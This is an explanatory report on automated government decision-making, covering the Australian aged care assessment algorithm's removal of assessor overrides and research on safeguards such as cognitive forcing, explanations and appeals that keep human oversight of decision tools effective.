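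The commission made 57 recommendations. Two of them concerned automated decisions in general. One asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services, under which:

- people affected by a decision would have a clear way to seek review
- departments' websites would say that they use automated decisions and explain the process in plain language
- business rules and algorithms would be available for independent experts to examine

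The other called for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easy the systems are to use.

### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

An older person who wants government-funded help at home first has an assessment, usually with a nurse or allied health professional. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on a Senate inquiry hearing, says the assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and about 24% of assessments take place by phone. The assessor enters the answers into the IAT, which includes 11 clinically validated tests.

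An algorithm then uses the answers to choose a level. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers:

1. what the person can do physically and mentally
2. how well the person's needs are already being met
3. "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and support

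The result is one of eight levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. A mistake of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A separate algorithm decides how urgent the case is. A second official, the assessment delegate, then makes the formal decision.

Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields. The notes help them draw up a support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If an assessor notices that a man with dementia keeps leaving the gas on, this can affect his funding only if one of the set questions covers it.

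### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025, official guidance still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025). From 1 November 2025, when the Support at Home programme began, a new manual stopped assessors from moving a person from one level of ongoing home support to another. They could still override the result to recommend other types of care, such as end-of-life or residential care.

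The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing papers include talking points for calls to assessment organisations just before the change. One prepared question, about how the department knows that the algorithm will be right, includes the statement "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The prepared answer is that the algorithm is based on data from over 22,000 assessments and that the department will monitor and update it. This answer is weak because a large dataset doesn't show that the funding levels match people's needs.

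According to The Medical Republic, the Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. If so, the May 2025 guidance offered assessors a power that the government had decided about a year earlier to abolish. In the testimony the article quotes, however, an official linked the budget to the decision to use an algorithm, and said only that the decision to remove the override was "made by government". The released emails show officials still discussing scenarios for the new guidance in the second half of October 2025, less than two weeks before it took effect.

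The legal basis is also disputed. The department told assessors that rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets the criteria for each level and doesn't allow a different one. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objects that the rule doesn't mention overriding. Scarr sits on the committee that examined the Rules and says nothing suggested to the committee that guidelines would prevent overrides. Both could be right, because a rule that fully determines each person's level prevents exceptions without mentioning them. A committee could easily approve such a rule without noticing that assessors would lose their discretion.

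### What the trials tested

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Officials disclosed this at a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question departments about their spending. They also disclosed that the department hadn't consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

The department says it did a lot of testing. In 2022 it ran a small trial in which actors played older people, and in 2023 it collected 22,002 real assessments over three months. It has also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. The early trials tested the questions and supplied data for building the algorithm, and assessors in the 2022 trial could still override the result. None of this was a trial of the final algorithm without an override.

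The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 data, and its report is among the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing papers. The firm mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. Its scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected funding, and understood that further test results would help determine how much responsibility people kept.

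The figure of 22,000 assessments also overstates the evidence for some parts of the tool. Assessors used the depression scale and two incontinence scales in under 3% of cases each, or fewer than 660. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for those tests. That is reasonable, but it leaves much less data on the people who did.

According to Open Forum, a better method would be to check what care people with different needs require and whether the services they get lead to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need, and experts can disagree.

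### What the review figures can't show

The department received 170 requests for internal review in 2024–25, under the old system, and 989 in roughly the first seven months of the new one, or about ten times as many per month. By early June 2026 it had finalised 606 of them, according to Liao.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
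| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

Reviewers therefore changed 132 of the 224 decisions they are known to have considered on the merits, or 59%. As a share of all finalised requests, the June figure is 22%, compared with 13% (24 of 181) in an earlier count given to the Senate inquiry.

None of these percentages is an error rate for the algorithm. As with the UnitedHealth appeals, people who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than those who don't. A reviewer may also change a decision because the assessor entered a wrong answer or the person's health has worsened. And if reviewers have to apply the same Rules, they may affirm a result that clinicians would consider wrong.

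The figure the government prefers to cite has similar problems. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that only half a percent of 260,000 assessments between September and March had led to a request for review. Two of those months were before the override ended. Many older people may also not request a review because they are ill, don't know how the tool reached its result, or can't face a process that takes up to 90 days.

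To estimate the error rate, the department could take a random sample of assessments and have independent clinicians set a level for each person without seeing the algorithm's level. Even a few hundred cases would be more informative than all 989 requests.

### The case for a fixed result

The government's best argument is that assessors treated similar people differently under the old system. A department official told the Senate inquiry that 20% to 25% of approved home-care packages were at level four, then the highest level, but that the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Any regional differences in frailty probably don't explain such a large gap. Rae also credits the consistent rules with shortening waits for an assessment, which reached ten months at their worst and now have a median of under a month.

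The department says the tool isn't AI, because it applies rules set out in law. Rae adds that humans still do the clinical assessment and only the application of the rules is automatic. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, an official replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and that it accurately represents the person.

This does check the answers, but not whether the rules suit the person. Two people who give the same answers will get the same level, even if the questions miss something important about both of them. HelloCare describes a woman with vascular dementia and other conditions who needed care around the clock, but whom the tool classed as having no impairment. One case can't show how common such results are. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it gave the government more than 150 examples, but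 providers have an interest in higher funding. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine is harder to dismiss. It called the tool "unsafe", according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026).

Whether the tool counts as AI makes little difference to the people it assesses. Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic. The label could matter legally, though, because Australian agencies' duty to assess their uses of AI may not cover tools that aren't AI.

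The regional differences are a good reason to have a common scale, but they don't justify banning every exception. The department could have allowed overrides with written reasons and compared override rates between regions. If assessors in one region raised far more people to the top level than assessors elsewhere, the department could have reviewed those cases.

### Attempts to restore discretion

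The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began an investigation in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that it at first covered complaints about the tool, not the tool itself. The government then made or proposed several changes before the investigation ended.

In June, it began letting assessors correct genuine errors in a finished assessment. If the corrected answers produce a different level, the assessor's manager decides which result is more appropriate, but can choose only between the algorithm's two results. The change doesn't help someone whose answers were right the first time.

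On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. Only Labor, the governing party, voted against it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. That morning, Rae promised a narrower change that would let a delegate refer an unusual case to the head of the department. Rae had claimed that the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026) calls these figures unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

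The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he also found that the department hadn't complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions. The investigation is strong evidence about the law and the safeguards, but it doesn't show how often people get the wrong level because it didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct.

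The table compares who could depart from the algorithm's level under each proposal.

| Proposal | Who decides | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The head of the department | When a delegate refers a complex case | The government expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 |
| Senate bill | A qualified assessor | When clinical judgement suggests the result is wrong | Passed by the Senate, but still needs the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority |
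| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | When the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | Noted by the department |

Escalation could work if such cases are as rare as Rae expects, but if they are common, they will queue at one senior official's office, and delegates may stop referring them. A Senate committee has also called for a human override, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government has ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

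The Royal Commission recommended a general legal framework in 2023, but it is still only planned. The Attorney-General will lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Until the framework exists, each department must largely decide for itself how to apply the lessons of Robodebt.

### Where an assessment could have caught the failures

Most of these failures were detectable before launch, with tests that would have cost little compared with the schemes themselves.

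| Failure | Step at which to catch it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averages didn't match fortnightly earnings | Design | Recalculate 100 closed cases from payslips and compare the debts |
| Robodebt treated silence as agreement | Tracing the output | Follow a letter that nobody answers |
| Nobody had shown that the IAT's levels matched people's needs | Trial | Have clinicians set levels without seeing the algorithm's |
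| The IAT ignored assessors' notes | Tracing the output | Look for needs that appear only in the notes |
| Assessors lost the override | Before the change of policy | Assess the tool again as one that decides alone |
| Outsiders couldn't check the IAT's calculations | Before launch | Ask an independent expert to reproduce some results |

Finding a problem wouldn't necessarily have stopped either scheme. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that debts based on averaged income might not be lawful, but Robodebt went ahead. A confidential impact assessment could have been ignored too, whereas publishing it would have given welfare lawyers the legal argument years before the government conceded it in court.

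The IAT's calculations raise a similar problem. In an October 2025 email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing papers, an official discussing the Royal Commission's recommendation on expert scrutiny wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm. The official also noted that the Rules set out the first two layers but not the equations for the third. The department published information about the algorithm only on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman wasn't sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

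The most important decision about the IAT was to remove the override. An assessment of the earlier version could have rated the risk as moderate because assessors could correct bad results, but that reasoning no longer held once they couldn't. The department also lost evidence of weaknesses in the algorithm. When assessors could adjust results freely, a cluster of overrides for people with dementia, for example, would have pointed to one. The software still prompts for a reason when someone overrides a level, but the talking points describe overrides outside the guidance as something for assessment organisations to manage under their contracts.

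## Choosing safeguards and testing them

Suppose the benefits agency runs a drill and finds that its officers refuse half of the honest claims flagged as fraud. It could redesign their screens, train them differently, give them more time or make appeals easier. These safeguards act on different parts of the decision, so the agency should know why officers follow the flag before it picks one.

### Recording a judgement first

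The simplest way to stop a score from anchoring an officer is to hide it until she has entered a provisional decision. She then sees the score and can change her mind, and the software records both decisions.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, and gave them advice from a supposed AI system either before or after they made their own judgement. Incorrect advice affected their judgements, particularly when it came first. In the face-matching experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, performance fell steeply when the AI system's prediction was wrong. That paper suggests offering AI only as a second opinion, though it calls the evidence preliminary.

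Recording first answers also gives an assessor the data for the best measures of reliance. The main drawbacks are that it takes time and that an officer who has committed herself to an answer may reject a correct flag. The EDPS's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), suggests this method for tasks that aren't time-sensitive, a condition that excludes most sepsis alerts.

A second officer can help too. In what the EDPS calls a parallel review, two people decide without knowing each other's answer. In a sequential review, the second person checks the first person's decision and may anchor on it. Parallel review doubles the staff time, so a benefits agency might keep it for refusals that could leave a family homeless.

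### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people before they quickly accept an answer, so that they reason about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in 2021. They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

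| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. It made no real difference to accuracy across all the meals, which suggests that people also turned down some good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a plain delay may be worth trying before anything more elaborate.

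Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improve appropriate reliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in "need for cognition", the inclination to do demanding mental work by choice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also reports that people high in this trait benefit more from forcing. Cognitive forcing may therefore do least for the officers who need it most, and an average improvement could hide this.

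Buçinca's participants also disliked the interventions, which slowed them down, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. The article quotes another researcher, Riva, who thinks professionals in high-stakes work may accept such friction but consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. Companies that run shopping sites are therefore unlikely to add it voluntarily. There is even less evidence for chat assistants, because *AI Watchdog* found no test of forcing as a defence against manipulative designs in longer conversations.

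Interrupting people only when they seem too trusting can limit the burden on them. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses when users' trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and made decisions more accurate. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not make people less likely to ignore good advice. A benefits office can't ask officers to rate their trust before every claim, but it could add pauses for the kinds of claim on which the tool is most often wrong.

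### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can help people spot a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Effort seems to explain some of the difference. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the output took less effort than doing the task unaided. For example, a benefits officer can't quickly check an explanation such as "Income pattern: +0.31", but she can check "No payslips for March or April; employer's letter on page 6" in half a minute. Before an agency pays for an explanation feature, it can time how long staff take to check the output and how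 long they take to do the task unaided.

Raees and Papangelis report that several common designs had no effect on appropriate reliance, including explanations based on similar examples or on the weight of each input, and displays of the system's uncertainty. The EDPS nevertheless recommends confidence scores. These may help in some offices, but an assessor shouldn't count them as a safeguard without testing them.

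Some designers leave explanations incomplete so that users have to think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding shortest paths and 210 people correcting text. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If officers can check an explanation, designers have little reason to leave part of it out.

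A more promising idea is to show reasons why the output might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* found benefits from giving users these counter-explanations when their trust was high and supporting explanations when it was low. For example, a screen that shows a fraud flag could also list innocent reasons for missing payslips, such as a change of job.

### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system gave its advice as a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased.

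Replacing "refuse" with "high fraud risk" may not achieve much in a benefits office, despite this striking result from a change in presentation. Green and Chen's participants became less willing to accept risk after seeing a percentage without a recommendation. Showing the officer which documents are missing, with no overall score, would be safer. But she would lose the tool's combined assessment, which may be better than her own, and the designers would still choose which facts she sees first.

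### Training and warnings

Warnings are the cheapest safeguard and probably one of the weakest. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Training that directly exposes people to a system's failures looks better, and the EDPS reports research in which it reduced automation bias. Instead of showing officers a slide about the bias, the agency could have them decide claims with wrong flags and then tell them which wrong flags they missed. Security screening has a permanent version of this called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefits agency could do the same with closed claims.

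### Time, authority and protection

The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, sets four conditions for effective oversight. The system must let people intervene, they must have the information to evaluate its output, they must be able to override it when appropriate, and their intentions must fit the role. A better screen helps mainly with the first two. It won't help an officer who has six minutes for a check that takes ten, or whose manager questions every approval.

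Giving officers four more minutes on each of 10,000 flagged claims a year is expensive, because it adds about 667 hours of work. Protecting officers from blame costs less but takes more effort from managers. Managers can review equal samples of the outputs that officers followed and rejected, and ask for a reason in both cases. When something goes wrong, the EDPS wants organisations to examine the whole process. It compares blaming the overseer to the label "pilot error", which can obscure poor training or a badly designed cockpit.

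Researchers know less about how well these measures work. In 2022, Green listed operator training, written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides as practices that still needed evaluation. Supervisor approval may stop bad overrides, but it could easily backfire by making it easier to follow a bad output.

An assessor also needs to know why people follow a system's recommendations, because the right safeguard depends on the reason. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If officers agree because the tool is good, giving them more authority to override it will change little, and a new screen will do little for officers who are afraid to disagree.

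### Appeal for subjects

An appeal can catch errors that both the tool and the officer missed, because the claimant may know something that isn't in the file. The EDPS says people need an explanation clear enough to let them challenge the decision, and it recommends simple feedback channels and anonymous reporting. The person who hears the appeal should form a view before seeing the original score, because otherwise it may anchor both decisions.

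Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to exercise that right. An agency can reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. The EDPS warns that such sampling still comes after the harm, and that it can miss errors affecting small groups unless the sample represents them.

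### Green's case against human oversight

Laws often treat human involvement as the main safeguard. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input.

In Green's view, none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. People with real discretion often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Policies that call for meaningful input usually require overseers to understand the system and consider all the evidence, but explanations don't reliably help people find errors, and people over-rely on algorithms even when told not to.

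An agency typically buys a tool because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making the predictions themselves.

Green also objects that oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, and both the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even if investigators accepted every correct match and rejected nine in ten of the wrong ones, out of 100 matches they would accept four correct ones and about ten wrong ones. Most of the people they pursued would still be the wrong ones.

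Green is less convincing on the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *Loomis*, which allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green objects that a score is useless if it can't change decisions. But a score could properly affect some sentences without changing Loomis's.

Green would replace the reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight", which has two stages:

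1. The agency justifies in writing why the tool suits the decision, and gives evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It tests people using the tool before launch, first laypeople and then practitioners, and plans how to monitor them afterwards.
2. The agency publishes this report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before the agency can use the tool.

There are precedents for the second stage. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

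### What European law and guidance require

Article 14 of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, monitor how it works, override it, and stay aware of automation bias. It doesn't require suppliers to show that overseers catch errors. Article 14 will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act in December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices in August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

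Requiring proof would be difficult because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether bias distorted a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Suppliers can state a system's expected accuracy, but overseers must also protect fundamental rights, and a supplier and an employer may disagree about, for example, what makes hiring fair. For such decisions, an agency could test officers on cases where experienced reviewers agree and treat the other cases as having no settled answer.

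The EDPS agrees with Green more than its long list of improvements suggests. It says that oversight can't fix a system that is unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights, and it supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight performs. The four conditions can still help identify why oversight fails, but an office could appear to meet all of them and still catch few errors.

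### Professionals overseeing biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a Joint Research Centre experiment on hiring and lending that shows in more detail how oversight can fail. In the experiment, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI advice, some used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others used a "generic" system that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

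Participants with the generic system had several of the usual safeguards. The researchers told them that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and participants could choose either applicant.

The AI's bias still affected participants' decisions. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared when they used the fair system, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair system didn't reduce nationality bias.

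Participants followed neither system very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A biased tool can therefore shift decisions even in a group that often rejects its advice, so a high override rate doesn't prove that decisions are protected from the tool's bias.

The experiment used simplified applicants, whose "performance" was adding up numbers or returning money in a game. Most participants would have earned more by following either system, so they had some reason to accept biased advice. The evidence that staff put their company's interests before fairness is weaker, because it comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, who also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers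 data on their own performance and possible biases, as part of a wider system that doesn't depend on individuals.

### What Green's argument defeats

Green's evidence and the Joint Research Centre's experiment are strong reasons not to assume that someone who can override a tool will correct its errors, but they don't show that people never can. Hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores when they had heard the call themselves. In the Wisconsin trial, automatically following the recommendation would probably have made the judge's decisions worse. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question.

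So the argument is a reason to reject untested oversight, but not oversight that passes a realistic test, which Green's own proposal would allow. The objection about legitimacy would still apply even if the oversight passed perfectly. If a surveillance system violates people's rights, correcting its errors makes it more accurate but doesn't stop the violation. That is a reason to settle whether the system's purpose is acceptable before discussing who will supervise it.

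The proposal's weak point is that, when evidence is missing, Green would usually leave the decision to people alone, though their decisions may be untested too and may be worse. Any test should therefore include officers working without the tool. It is still fair to put the burden of proof on the agency that wants the change, especially when a family could lose its home because of a mistake. Democratic approval is also a limited safeguard, because a council might approve a harsh tool that affects only an unpopular minority.

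### A procedure for choosing

1. Ask whether the tool would be acceptable if officers caught every error. If not, stop.
2. Consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Green would leave a decision to people if it needs much discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, and mostly to the algorithm if the reverse is true. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the tool helps.
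3. Use the decision map to find where judgement is being lost, then choose a safeguard from the table.
4. Write down the result that would count as success, and test the safeguard on closed cases.
5. Repeat the test after six months of use, because officers may learn to click through a prompt.

| What goes wrong | Safeguard to try | Result that would show it works |
|---|---|---|
| The score anchors the officer | Record her decision first | Wrong refusals fall towards the level without a flag, and she still accepts most correct flags |
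| She accepts flags without checking | A forced pause, or an explanation linked to the documents | She catches more planted errors, including after six months |
| The score changes what she cares about | Show facts without a score or recommendation | She needs as much evidence to refuse as officers without the tool |
| She sees the error but follows the flag | More time, clear authority and equal review of both choices | Her private judgement and her official decision match |
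| Nobody opens low-ranked cases | Random checks of those cases | The checks find few serious errors, and any pattern leads to a change in the ranking |
| Skill fades | Regular work without the tool | Unaided test results stay at the level before launch |
| The subject can't correct a mistake | Appeal to a new reviewer, plus random checks of refusals | Serious errors are rare among refusals that nobody appealed |

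Suppose the agency tests a first-decision screen on 1,000 closed claims that the tool flagged, of which 700 were fraudulent and 300 honest. Three similar groups of officers each decide all of them, with these invented results:

| What officers see | Honest claims refused | Fraudulent claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 60 | 420 |
| Flag before the file | 150 | 595 |
| Flag after their first decision | 90 | 560 |

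Asking officers for a first decision prevents 60 wrong refusals but lets 35 more fraudulent claims through. If it adds two minutes to each claim, the agency uses about 33 minutes of staff time for each wrong refusal prevented. Officers still refuse 30 more honest claimants and catch 140 more frauds than when they see no flag. The agency can judge whether this is good enough if it set its standard in advance; otherwise it will be tempted to choose whichever comparison favours the tool.

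The agency shouldn't use the tool to advise officers if those who use it with the best safeguard still do worse by that standard than officers without the tool. It should also reject the tool if it can't pay for proper checks, won't let staff depart from the output, or can't devise a credible test for a decision that could do serious harm. It may be better to automate the decision openly, with a proper appeal, if the tool is accurate, the decision needs little discretion and officers only add mistakes.

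Before launch, the agency should also name the person who can switch the tool off and the test result that would require them to do so.
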